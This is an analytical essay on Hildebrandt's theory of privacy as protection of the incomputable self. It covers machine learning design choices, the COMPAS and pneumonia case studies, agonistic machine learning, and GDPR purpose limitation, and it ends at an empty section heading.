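# Mireille Hildebrandt on Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self

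## Why Hildebrandt calls the self incomputable

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt proposed understanding privacy as protection of the incomputable self. She calls the self incomputable because she thinks no body of data settles who a person is. Data describe people from the outside, and whoever turns a life into data has to choose what to count, so two computations can produce quite different descriptions of the same person. Hildebrandt wants the law to stop companies and governments from treating any one of those descriptions as the truth about somebody. She is worried about machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in past data and apply them to new cases. Lenders, courts and advertisers use such programs to score people they have never met.

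Hildebrandt (2019) set out the argument in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, an article in the journal *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*. She held a research professorship on law and technology at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and a part-time chair in the computing institute of Radboud University in Nijmegen. The article began as a paper for a conference on theorising privacy at Tel Aviv University in January 2018, which she organised with the law professors Michael Birnhack and Julie Cohen. Much of its philosophical core already appears in *Implications of profiling practices on democracy*, an earlier report from FIDIS, a European research network on identity.

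### How other people help to make a self

Hildebrandt starts from the idea that privacy is an affordance, the psychologist James Gibson's term for something an environment makes possible for those who live in it. Cohen (2019) explains in *Turning Privacy Inside Out* that an affordance lies in the relation between a place and a creature, as when a meadow affords walking or a lake affords swimming. Walls afford privacy, and so do friends who respect a silence and courts that enforce a right against intruders. Without them, nobody has any privacy to assert. Software is now part of homes, friendships and institutions, so privacy increasingly depends on how engineers design that software.

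On Hildebrandt's account, these surroundings shelter a self that other people help to form. She borrows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between two sides of identity, idem and ipse. Idem is sameness. Two ciabattas, in the FIDIS example, are the same kind of bread, and a loaf is the same loaf it was yesterday. Ipse is selfhood, the position of the one who speaks and acts. Hildebrandt uses the pair as tools for thinking and does not look for them in separate parts of the brain.

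Suppose a teacher tells a twelve-year-old that she is weak at maths. The label belongs to idem because it groups her with certain other pupils and implies that she will be much the same next month. But she is also the person the teacher is addressing, and she has to respond. She can accept the label and stop trying, dispute the test, or work through the summer and outgrow the label. Ipse is the self that responds, and the label cannot include that response.

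Looking inward does not get around this. The American philosopher George Herbert Mead observed that when the "I" tries to observe itself, it finds a "me", an object with traits. The pupil who concludes "I panic in exams" has described a "me", and the "I" who drew the conclusion is again left out of the description. She also relies on other people to reach that conclusion. Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher, held that people come to have a self by imagining how they look to others, which he called ex-centricity. FIDIS says more bluntly that people have no privileged access to their own identity, because they learn who they are from the feedback they get.

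Hildebrandt argues that a pupil whose teacher calls her weak can resist the label, rather than become a product of the teacher's opinion, because of what sociologists call double contingency. Each of two people anticipates what the other expects, knowing that the other is doing the same, and neither can be certain. The pupil guesses that the teacher expects her to give up. The teacher may have used the word "weak" to provoke her, guessing how she would take it. Natural language adds to the uncertainty, since "weak" could mean weak at fractions, this term, or for this class.

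Hildebrandt finally draws on Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new. Every birth brings this capacity into the world, and adults keep exercising it when they learn or change course. Arendt distinguished acting from behaving, and held that new things happen against the statistical odds. She also thought people could lose this capacity, which is the danger at stake. She worried that behaviourism, the psychology that studies only observable conduct, might become true even if it was false when she wrote.

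### Three meanings of "incomputable"

Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" in three senses that do not support the same conclusion. One is mathematical. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable when no single algorithm can answer every instance of it correctly; the standard example is whether an arbitrary program will ever stop running. Hildebrandt connects this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that in a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor refuted. She adds David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, from which she concludes that no learning algorithm is sure to do best on new data.

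The theorems are sound, but they give her argument little support. They apply equally to data about tides and data about people, and a program could predict nearly everything a person does without contradicting any of them. Hildebrandt quickly moves on to what she calls a preliminary question, whether anyone can put real-life events into formal terms.

Her answer is yes, but something gets lost, because datafication, the turning of events or people into machine-readable data, is a kind of translation. A mark of 41 per cent, for example, leaves out the fire alarm during the test and the clever method that went wrong in the last line. People err when they mistake the data for the event or person it describes. This sense of "incomputable", too, covers tides and everything else in the physical world, and Hildebrandt says explicitly that the incomputability she has in mind is not rooted there.

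She roots it in the first-person perspective. Any formal description of a person yields a "her", a "him" or an "it". If the school logged the pupil's every keystroke and eye movement, it would have a far richer record, still in the third person. No extra column would fix that, because the gap is one of standpoint and not of quantity. Here the argument has real strength: it does not depend on machine learning being bad at its job, so better models leave it untouched. The price is that bad predictions cannot support it either. (The terms also wobble a little. Hildebrandt first puts Mead's "me" on the idem side, then counts "I" and "me" together as the incomputable self, on the ground that a "me" is always tied to an "I".)

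Hildebrandt accepts that all of a person's interactions can be computed, but in many different ways, none of them final. One program might rate the pupil on speed, another on her progress since September, and a third on the kinds of mistakes she makes, and the three might rank her quite differently against her classmates. For Hildebrandt, agency consists of finding a way among such possible identities. She rejects the picture of a "tiny incomputable essence" surrounded by a calculable remainder. Joshi (2020), in *Privacy Theory 101*, a short summary for an Indian policy centre, comes close to that picture when he describes machine learning as an attempt to formalise attributes that cannot be known through its techniques.

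Hildebrandt (2022) summarised the position in three steps in her lecture slides, *The New 'Methodenstreit' in ML*: what matters is incomputable; it can nevertheless be made computable; and this can be done in different ways, and the difference matters. She also treats all data as proxies that stand in for something else, as income does for well-being and labelled X-rays do for correct diagnoses. Whether a proxy is good depends on the purpose.

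The third step follows less easily from the first than the summary suggests. A thing might escape complete description and still have one best approximation, as a coastline does at a given scale. The first-person argument shows that no description is the self, but not that many rival descriptions have roughly equal standing. Those rivals arise from datafication, where somebody has to pick the proxies, and later from the choice of task, success measure and training data. So the claim that the self is incomputable rests on the first-person perspective, but the more modest point about translation matters more in practice than Hildebrandt acknowledges.

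### From relations to environments

An obvious objection to this argument is that teachers, doctors and neighbours have always described people in the third person without destroying their selves, so it is unclear why a computer's description should be worse.

Part of the answer is that the pupil can imagine her teacher's point of view. Cohen, who cites Hildebrandt on this point, argues that people form a self by taking in how others see them, and that automated systems disrupt this process because nobody can imagine their perspective. Hildebrandt's own answer is that a relational account of privacy, which considers only the dealings between self and others, is incomplete. It needs to become ecological by also considering the technology through which those dealings pass. Speech and print leave room for interpretation, so competing readings of a person arise without anyone planning them, whereas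 someone has to design that room into a data-driven environment.

To explain the mechanism, Hildebrandt turns to the computer scientist Philip Agre, whose *Surveillance and capture* compares two models of privacy. The familiar surveillance model draws on visual metaphors, such as Big Brother watching, and on memories of secret police. The capture model draws on metaphors from language and describes how organisations rearrange human activities so that computers can track them in real time.

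Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, later divided capture into five stages, using a lending library as one of his examples. An analyst first reduces lending to elements such as patrons, books, and the acts of checking out, returning or declaring a book missing (analysis). The analyst then writes a formal grammar that generates every permitted sequence of those acts (articulation). The library makes people follow the grammar, for instance by using a theft detector and a guard at the door to stop books leaving without a checkout (imposition). Bar codes and scanners record each step (instrumentation). The accumulated records become available for other uses, from giving advice to marketing and surveillance (elaboration). The activity has therefore changed before anyone might complain about how the data are used.

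Hildebrandt pairs this with "machinic neoplatonism", Dan McQuillan's phrase. Neoplatonism here is the belief that a hidden mathematical order lies behind experience and is more real than experience itself. McQuillan calls data science machinic because it puts that belief into practice. Organisations turn predictions into pre-emptive measures, which build the supposed order into the world. Hildebrandt illustrates the belief with Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 remark that he would bet on a fundamental mathematical law underlying human social relationships. One remark is weak evidence that data science rests on such a belief. A bank can buy credit scores because they are cheap and seem to work, without believing anything about ultimate reality. The case that these practices cause harm does not depend on the claim about neoplatonism.

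It only requires people to act on the inferences. If the school's software predicts that the pupil will struggle with algebra and gives her easier exercises as a result, she will do less algebra and may well struggle with it by June. The prediction may have been wrong in September, but a check in June would find it accurate. FIDIS quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig on the same loop, in which a system fits people into a pattern and feeds the pattern back to them as options, and their choices reinforce it.

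People also adjust on purpose. Agre discusses a public display that guessed passers-by's interests from their head movements. Its designers found that people wanted clearer cues so they could learn which movements would control it. Hildebrandt fears that heavy reliance on such systems could lead to a "shrinking of the inner self", as people adopt the logic of the feedback to get by. She presents this as a conjecture, giving a reason to expect the effect but no measurement of it.

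### What other conceptions of privacy miss

In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) distinguishes three perspectives on privacy: limited access to a private sphere, control over personal information, and freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's identity. Hildebrandt's conception descends from the third view, which FIDIS takes from Agre and his co-author Marc Rotenberg.

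The pupil's case shows why Hildebrandt thinks privacy requires more than secrecy or control. The school can keep the pupil's file secret and still use it to steer her. Control helps somewhat more, since her parents might refuse to hand over her data, but the software can learn from a million other children and apply the result to her based on a few of her answers. Hildebrandt points out that data and inferences can change the options someone has without being personal data. Cohen adds that predictive systems infer what people withhold, and that consent notices tend to be too vague to inform anyone.

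Differential privacy makes the sharpest contrast because it is a computation. It guarantees mathematically that the result of an analysis will hardly depend on any one person's record. Let M be a randomised analysis, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) for all such D, D′ and S. The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a given person took part.

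Speaking at a workshop on the subject at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley, Hildebrandt (2019) granted in *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self* that the method lowers the risk of picking individuals out of aggregate data. But she objected that it leaves them open to manipulation, precisely because the individual makes no difference to the result. A school system could learn from a protected dataset that slow answers go with low marks, and then hold back every child who answers slowly. She added that the method can even help profiling, by making it comply with the law and giving the impression that computation has solved privacy. These are not flaws in the mathematics, but they show that the method can protect people's data without protecting them from how others use the patterns found in it.

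### Whether such a right is too vague

A lawyer will ask how a court should apply a right to remain indeterminate. Cohen, though sympathetic to the account of the self, calls the broad human-rights language of privacy "operationally meaningless" until someone translates it into more specific rules. The FIDIS text says privacy is vague because the self it protects is indeterminate. That may be right, but it doesn't help a judge decide a case. A better answer to the lawyer is that judges already work with vague terms. The European Court of Human Rights, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, declines to define private life exhaustively, but it still decides cases about it.

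At the end of the article, Hildebrandt writes that a practical right protects incomputability "in part" by letting people reject computation or demand to be computed in alternative ways. In the 2019 slides, she calls the aim "multi-computability" and illustrates it with the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one looks at it. She does not ask courts to measure the self, and a court could check such a right without any theory of selfhood. It could ask whether the school let the pupil's parents opt for a teacher's assessment, and whether the school tried a second way of modelling her work and got a different answer.

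The right to refuse is clearer than the right to a different computation, at least where a human alternative exists. A school could nominally satisfy the second right by offering two models that use the same bad data. Someone has to decide how many alternatives are enough, how different they must be and who pays for them, and we can't work that out from the philosophy of the self.

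## The design choices inside a machine learning system

A demand to be computed differently makes sense only if the system's designers could have built it differently. Hildebrandt therefore spends the middle of her article on how a machine learns, using computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook example of a program that learns to play checkers. Even in checkers, where the rules are fixed and nobody disputes who won, the designer has to make choices at nearly every step.

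### Teaching a program to play checkers

In Mitchell's definition, a program learns if its performance at some task T, scored by a measure P, improves with experience E. In lecture slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) gives the example of a program for which T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won in the world tournament, and E is practice against itself. Self-play takes almost no resources, but Mitchell asks whether it is representative of the goal. A program trained only against its own style of play may lose badly to a champion. The school from the previous section faces a similar choice about P. It could score its software on whether it predicts most pupils' marks within five points, or on how many struggling pupils it finds, and a program might do well on one measure and badly on the other.

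The designer then assumes a target function, the ideal relation between inputs and outputs. Hildebrandt explains that a function mapping each board straight to the best move is hard to learn, because the best move depends on replies that nobody knows yet. Mitchell instead uses a function V that gives every board a number: 100 if the program has won, −100 if it has lost and 0 for a draw. An unfinished board gets the value of the best final board that optimal play can reach from it. The program picks the legal move that leads to the highest V. This definition is correct but impractical, since computing V means playing every game out to the end, so the program uses an approximation, written V̂.

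Mitchell gives the approximation this form:

V̂(b) = w₀ + w₁·bp + w₂·rp + w₃·bk + w₄·rk + w₅·bt + w₆·rt

Here bp and rp are the numbers of black and red pieces on board b, and bk and rk are the numbers of black and red kings. bt is the number of red pieces that black could take next turn, and rt is the number of black pieces that red could take. The w's are weights for the program to learn. Mitchell could have chosen a neural network or a set of rules instead. The program can learn seven weights from few practice games, and a person can read them. But any two boards with the same six counts get the same value, even if black is hopelessly trapped on one of them. A richer formula could tell the boards apart, but it would need more practice games and might fit accidental features of those games.

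To adjust the weights, the program compares its score for a board with its score for the board at its next turn. It multiplies the difference by each count and by a small constant, such as 0.1, and adds the result to that count's weight. If a board with two threatened red pieces scores 20 and the next one scores 30, the weight on threatened red pieces rises by 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2. A bigger constant speeds up learning but makes it less steady. The only outside evidence is who won, and Hildebrandt repeats Mitchell's warning that a player may reach excellent early positions and still lose the game through one later blunder.

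Finally, the designer checks the result on examples that the program did not train on. Hildebrandt mentions a typical split of 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for validation; holding back more examples leaves fewer for the program to learn from. She reserves "test set" for data that did not yet exist during training, whereas practitioners often use the term for old data that they keep aside until the end. Her stricter usage reflects her point that nobody can train a system on future data. Future games of checkers will be much like past ones because the rules stay the same, but a school that changes its syllabus cannot assume that its future data will resemble its past data.

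### Why a learner needs assumptions

The choice of formula is an example of inductive bias, the assumptions a system needs to go beyond its examples. Suppose a school records whether each pupil did the homework, attended regularly and passed last year. These three yes-or-no facts make eight kinds of pupil. Suppose also that all pupils of one kind get the same result, and that the school has seen five of the kinds. Each of the other three could pass or fail, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit the records perfectly. For any unseen kind, four of those rules predict a pass and four predict a fail.

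Mitchell calls bias-free learning futile for this reason. A learner without prior assumptions, in the words Hildebrandt quotes, "has no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances". If the learner assumes that a single fact decides the result, and the five known kinds passed exactly when they did the homework, the answers for the other three follow by logic. Mitchell defines inductive bias as the extra assumptions that would turn a system's guesses into deductions. The deductions can still be false if attendance matters too. A designer cannot avoid choosing a bias by favouring everything at once, since Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* that no algorithm can be favourably biased towards many targets at the same time.

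Hildebrandt finds the same idea in the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held in *Truth and Method* that nobody can begin to understand anything without some prejudice. A reader opens a book with expectations about what it will say, which do harm only if she refuses to question them. The parallel is helpful up to a point, but a reader can revise her expectations when a book doesn't fit them. A formula built on six counts has no way to detect that the position of the pieces matters, so a person has to notice this and change the formula.

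Mitchell's argument that bias is unavoidable applies to inductive bias, the assumptions needed to learn. "Bias" can also mean a pattern in the data, such as lower marks among pupils from one primary school, which may be real or may come from the way someone collected the marks. A third meaning is unfair discrimination, treating people worse because of their race or sex, or because of something that stands in for these. Hildebrandt separates inductive bias from bias in the data in a footnote, but her main text blurs them when it calls training data "necessarily biased" because algorithms need patterns. Mitchell's argument does not show that discrimination is necessary. Hildebrandt is right, though, that deleting a column marked "race" may only hide discrimination, since other columns can carry the same information. In her 2019 slides, *Saving ML from Crappy Applications*, she puts the question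 better by asking which bias a system has and how it was constructed.

### A pattern that was real and dangerous

In the mid-1990s, American researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), one system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, but without hospital care their risk was much higher.

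The most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could inspect. On one dataset it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although they knew how to repair the asthma error, they feared the neural network contained others they could not see. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived because doctors treated them aggressively.

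Hildebrandt's retelling is slightly imprecise. She writes of lower morbidity (illness), but the study predicted death. She lists asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as the misleading signs, while the 2015 paper lists asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and only tentatively extends the asthma explanation to the other two. Heart disease appears in later slides by Caruana (2022). Hildebrandt's 2019 slides tell the asthma story correctly, including the role of intensive care.

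The details don't affect Hildebrandt's main point that a model can score well on the data and still be wrong for its purpose. The records showed who died after the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know who would die if sent home. Testing the model on held-out patients could not reveal the mistake, because they had received the usual care too. Caruana adds in the slides that the same model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know what happens under usual care.

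The case gives less support to the idea that a model must be opaque to be accurate, which Hildebrandt also doubts. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that adds up a separate, readable curve for each feature, plus a few for pairs of features. On records of 14,199 patients it scored 0.857, slightly ahead of two opaque methods, and a doctor could see the asthma error in it and correct it.

### Who bears the errors

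Hildebrandt's other case is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. The reporters counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The base rates below follow from their counts.

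| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

A higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. Yet among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely to have received one. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2017 paper *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* Hildebrandt cites, showed that the two facts are connected:

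FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders the system flags as risky. The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders it does not flag. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

Suppose a system has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the system flags 300 of them. Those 300 must make up 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the system also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so the system flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 0.17.

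Suppose the designers want a false positive rate of 0.17 in both groups. If they keep PPV at 0.6, the system must miss about 371 of the 500 reoffenders in the first group, up from 200. If they keep FNR at 0.4 instead, PPV in that group must rise to about 0.78, so a flag there indicates a higher chance of reoffending than a flag in the other group. Choosing P therefore decides whether the errors fall on people who would not have reoffended or on the victims of those who do. Only equal base rates or perfect prediction would remove the conflict.

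Hildebrandt blames the gap on biased training data and on a design that was never required to correct it. But ProPublica examined scores and later arrests, not the training data, and the arithmetic holds for any imperfect score, whatever its training data. Designers can correct the gap she describes only by moving errors elsewhere. ProPublica's finding has held up fairly well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake changes the base rates and PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

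### Ground truth

All of these error rates are calculated as if the label "reoffended" were correct. Hildebrandt calls such labels ground truth and sees three problems with them. The first is that labels often depend on human expertise. A program trained on doctors' diagnoses imitates doctors, in her view without understanding medicine, and doctors who hand the work over may lose the skill. This problem applies to labels that record a judgement, but less to those that record an outcome. The checkers program, for example, learns from wins and losses, so its teacher's ability does not limit it.

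The labels may also contain a hidden bias, and a model that imitates them better will reproduce that bias more closely. The COMPAS study defined reoffending as a new arrest, so it counted someone who committed a burglary and was never caught as not having reoffended. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will have a higher base rate for the same conduct. The formula takes this base rate, p, as given, and adjusting the false positive rate won't show whether p measures crime or policing.

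Finally, people dispute the labels. Doctors disagree about diagnoses, and survey respondents misreport their own feelings or change their minds. If two teachers give the same essay 55 and 65, a program that predicts 55 is either exactly right or ten marks out, depending on which teacher's mark is the label. Better labels would help, but they are not enough. The pneumonia model went wrong even though death is about as clear a label as medicine offers.

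### Whether human behaviour has a target function

The no-free-lunch theorems, which apply to tides as much as to people, concern the same need for assumptions. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* gives a version in which any two predictors each beat the other on unseen cases for the same number of functions that fit the evidence. In the school example, any guess about the three unseen kinds of pupil gets an average of one and a half right across the eight rules. But this average matters only if all eight rules are equally likely. Success depends on assumptions that fit the problem, so if homework usually does help, a learner that assumes so will beat one that doesn't.

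Hildebrandt also argues that an ideal target function may exist for checkers, but that assuming one exists is "simply wrong" for human behaviour not constrained by unambiguous rules. Statistical learning works without such rules. It treats inputs and outcomes as draws from a probability distribution and looks for the function with the smallest expected error. If 70 of every 100 pupils with a certain record pass, the best estimate of the chance of passing with that record is 0.7, even though the record doesn't determine what any one pupil will do. This is compatible with double contingency and natality. The method does require a reasonably stable distribution, so that next year's pupils resemble this year's.

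Her worry is much stronger when predictions themselves disturb that stability. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the pneumonia work, notes that asthmatics have a lower risk only if doctors treat them quickly and aggressively. A hospital that sent them home because the model predicted low risk would make that prediction false.

Other predictions make themselves true, as the one about the pupil's algebra could. Suppose the school sets harder exercises for pupils with higher predicted marks, and one pupil's June mark is 30 plus half the mark the software predicts. If it predicts 40, she gets 50. The school retrains the software on that result, it predicts 50, and she gets 55. With further retraining, the numbers settle at 60, where prediction and result agree. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020),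 call such a point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining reaches one if outcomes react weakly enough to the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions.

A stable prediction may not be good for the pupil. If the software had predicted 80, she would have got 70. The prediction would have been ten marks too high, but she would have done ten marks better than with the stable prediction of 60. If P rewards only accuracy, the school will choose 60, and comparing that prediction with her actual mark will not reveal the ten marks she lost.

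How strongly real pupils react has to be measured. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and other colleagues studied nearly a decade of dropout predictions. The system ranked pupils' risk accurately. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no benefit.

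## What agonistic machine learning demands, and how the law could support it

The school in the last example could discover the pupil's lost marks only by trying another design. Hildebrandt wants to require such attempts. Under what she calls agonistic machine learning, companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to "explore and enable" other ways of turning the same person, event or action into data and modelling it.

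Enabling an alternative requires more than exploring it. A bank that builds a second credit model, compares it with the first and shelves it has explored an alternative, but to enable one it must let applicants have the second model count in their cases. Hildebrandt does not separate the two duties, but enabling is much more expensive, and it is the duty that would give people the right to be computed differently.

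### Why "agonistic"

Agonistic machine learning resembles adversarial procedure in court, where each side attacks the other's case. Hildebrandt avoids the word "adversarial" partly because security researchers already use "adversarial machine learning" for work on attacks against computer systems. She also wants to draw on existing theories of agonism, from the Greek word for contest.

The best-known account of agonism is that of the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, which Crawford (2016) summarises in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* Mouffe holds that conflict is always present in human societies, and that political questions force a choice between incompatible options that rational discussion cannot reconcile. In her view, any consensus is temporary and excludes somebody. A democracy therefore needs institutions through which people can dissent, and "real alternatives" for them to choose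 between.

Hildebrandt also draws on Carl DiSalvo and Arie Rip, who study technology. DiSalvo argues that designers can make things that open up disagreement and help more people take part in it. Rip, writing about how societies assess new technologies, describes agonism as collective learning that will, with luck, produce robust results. Like Rip, Hildebrandt wants to hear from the people a system affects, "not merely to be nice", but because they know things its designers don't.

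Crawford had asked whether an algorithm could be agonistic. Many of the algorithms that rank public information look like the opposite, since users see the winner but not the contest behind it. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit voted up a false theory that a missing student was one of the bombers. The ranking made it look as if the forum agreed, although many users were disputing the theory. Crawford suggests that sites such as YouTube keep a public record of arguments about removed content, as Wikipedia does on its "talk" pages. She also wants researchers to study both an algorithm's calculations and the people around it.

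Hildebrandt replies in a footnote that people can design algorithms in agonistic ways, but that it is not obvious a machine's decision can be agonistic. This seems right, because people cannot debate a credit score with the program that produced it. Any argument has to take place among people, before or after the program runs. She also leaves open whether an organisation should use machine learning at all, and expects comparing designs to help answer that for each application, so one possible outcome of the comparison has to be that nobody builds the system.

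### How to open a design to challenge

Hildebrandt's first requirement is that people examine who sets the task T, the performance metric P and the experience E, and whose concerns those choices serve. For a credit model, that could mean asking borrowers and debt advisers what the bank should count as a bad outcome before anyone trains the model.

For the rest, she relies on the social scientists Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts, who distinguish exploratory from confirmatory work. Exploratory researchers may try many tasks, models and metrics, but should disclose the whole sequence of choices. Otherwise a pattern found on the fortieth attempt looks like a successful prediction. Researchers who claim to have confirmed something should have preregistered the design, publishing their data preparation, model, metrics and predictions before seeing the results. Hildebrandt compares this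 with the disclosure rules for medical trials, which stop companies from hiding unfavourable trials or changing the measure of success halfway through.

In *Preregistration of machine learning research design*, Hildebrandt (2018) proposes extending the duty to anyone who puts a machine learning product on the market, and to every later update. She suggests that the EU could write it into its law on machinery. She wants to prevent what she calls P-hacking, in which a developer finds that a system scores 67 per cent on one metric and 98 per cent on another, and advertises only the 98. Such gaps are easy to produce. If 4 of every 100 borrowers never repay, a model that predicts repayment for everybody is right 96 per cent of the time but identifies none of the non-payers. Also reporting a second metric, such as the share of non-payers the model finds, would expose the problem.

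These rules would catch a lot of bad practice, but a company could follow all of them without consulting anybody. A bank, for example, can preregister a metric that suits only the bank. Preregistration stops it from switching metrics later and shows outsiders which one it chose. To contest that choice, outsiders also need rival models and a way to ask for them.

Hildebrandt would impose these legal duties once a company sells a system or an organisation uses it on people. She would exempt academic science, where she thinks researchers should set their own methods.

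### An invented loan case

An example with made-up numbers shows what a rival model can reveal. Ana, a freelancer, and Ben, who has a steady salary in an unstable industry, apply for the same loan, but the bank will lend to only one of them. The bank looks up 100 past borrowers with records like Ana's and 100 with records like Ben's.

| Out of 100 similar past borrowers | Like Ana | Like Ben |
|---|---|---|
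| Fell 90 days behind at some point | 20 | 10 |
| Fell 90 days behind, then repaid in full | 16 | 2 |
| Fell 90 days behind and never repaid in full | 4 | 8 |

If "default" means falling 90 days behind, Ana's risk is 20 per cent and Ben's is 10, so Ben gets the loan. If it means never repaying in full, her risk is 4 per cent and his is 8, so Ana gets it. Both definitions are defensible. The first gives the bank an early warning and reflects the work of chasing late payers, while the second tracks the money it never recovers. Each model may estimate its own kind of risk perfectly, so comparing their accuracy cannot show which definition the bank should use.

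More information might settle whether Ana or Ben is the better customer. Suppose a loan that is never fully repaid costs the bank €700 on average, and a borrower who falls behind but catches up costs it c euros. A hundred borrowers like Ana then cost 16c + 4 × 700, and a hundred like Ben cost 2c + 8 × 700. The totals are equal when c is €200. If late payers cost less than that, Ana is the better customer, and the bank has been refusing people like her by mistake. The bank's accountants can work out c, so the rival model has made it possible to resolve a dispute over a word by checking the bank's costs.

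### Whether the argument can end

The accountants' answer is the kind of result Hildebrandt hopes for. She wants designs to have "built-in falsifiability", so that people can test their assumptions and show when they are wrong. She appeals to the philosopher Karl Popper's idea of an open society, whose members are willing to see its mainstream beliefs refuted. Together with Rip's learning process, this suggests that debate improves designs until they are robust.

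Mouffe's theory offers no such expectation. Suppose c turns out to be €50 and the bank switches to the second definition. A debt charity might still object that the bank counts only its own losses. Lending to Ben could ruin him even if the bank recovers every cent, and Ana could lose a business if the bank refuses her a loan. No experiment will show how much weight the bank should give to those harms. Popper's method requires the parties to agree on what would count as failure, and the bank and the charity don't agree on that.

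Hildebrandt does not discuss the tension, though her position can accommodate it. Facts can settle some disputes about design, and Rip and Popper are good guides to those. For the others, Mouffe's view implies that whoever loses the argument needs a way to reopen it, even though the bank still has to lend or refuse today. A procedure that stops once the experts agree would not provide one. Mouffe's insistence on real alternatives also helps to rule out a bank that offers Ana two models built on the same definition of default. But a theory of contest between citizens does not by itself give a loan applicant any power over a bank, which owns the data and pays the modellers, so Hildebrandt turns to law to provide that power.

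### Purpose limitation as good method

Hildebrandt looks mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, though she says it is not enough without consumer, competition, tort and criminal law. The GDPR's principle of purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them in incompatible ways. She argues that this requirement, which businesses often see as an obstacle to machine learning, improves research because a machine cannot learn until someone defines what counts as improvement, and nobody can do that well without knowing what the system is for.

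Hildebrandt finds support in medical informatics. In 1991 Johan van der Lei formulated a "first law of informatics", under which people should use data only for the purpose for which they were collected, and should not use data collected without a purpose. He was concerned with valid conclusions rather than privacy. The pneumonia records, which came from patients under the usual care, show how reusing data can lead to invalid conclusions.

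As a rule of method, though, the first law is too strict, and Hildebrandt goes too far when she concludes that data collected for another purpose are unfit for a proper research design. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants, relied on arrest records, which the authorities had not collected to audit software. Outsiders who want to challenge a system will often have to reuse data. A better rule would require researchers to find out why and how the data were collected, and to check whether this distorts the answer to the new question.

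Hildebrandt also distinguishes an organisation's purpose, which has to make sense to the people whose data it uses, from the learning task, which has to be formal enough for a computer. This distinction limits what the legal principle can do. "Assessing whether applicants can repay" is a specific, legitimate purpose that fits both definitions of default, so the bank can comply fully without mentioning that it chose between them.

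General-purpose models pose a further problem for the argument. Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text, so T, P and E are all definite, but they are almost no guide to whether someone will later use the model to write poems or to screen tenants. Hildebrandt's claim that machines need a purpose to learn is still true of such a model, but it no longer helps much, because the purpose that training requires isn't the one that affects people. Purpose limitation can still be useful when someone puts the model to a particular use. A bank that uses a language model to read loan applications has to say what it is doing and can test the model on that job, but it cannot go back and choose the training data to suit.

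The EU may loosen the rules for training AI. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and in October 2026 the member states agreed their position in the Council of the EU. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by campaigner Max Schrems's privacy group, the Council's text presumes that companies have an overriding "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI, even data that people entered decades ago. An earlier draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), was more cautious. It allowed companies to rely on a legitimate interest "where appropriate", unless the person's own interests outweighed it, and kept the GDPR's other principles in force, which would include purpose limitation. Even under that draft, people would have little say over what a general-purpose model learns from them.

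None of this is law yet. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, reported in late November that final negotiations had not begun. The commissioner responsible hoped the European Parliament would settle its position in the first quarter of 2027, while a parliamentary adviser expected delays.

### Challenging a decision

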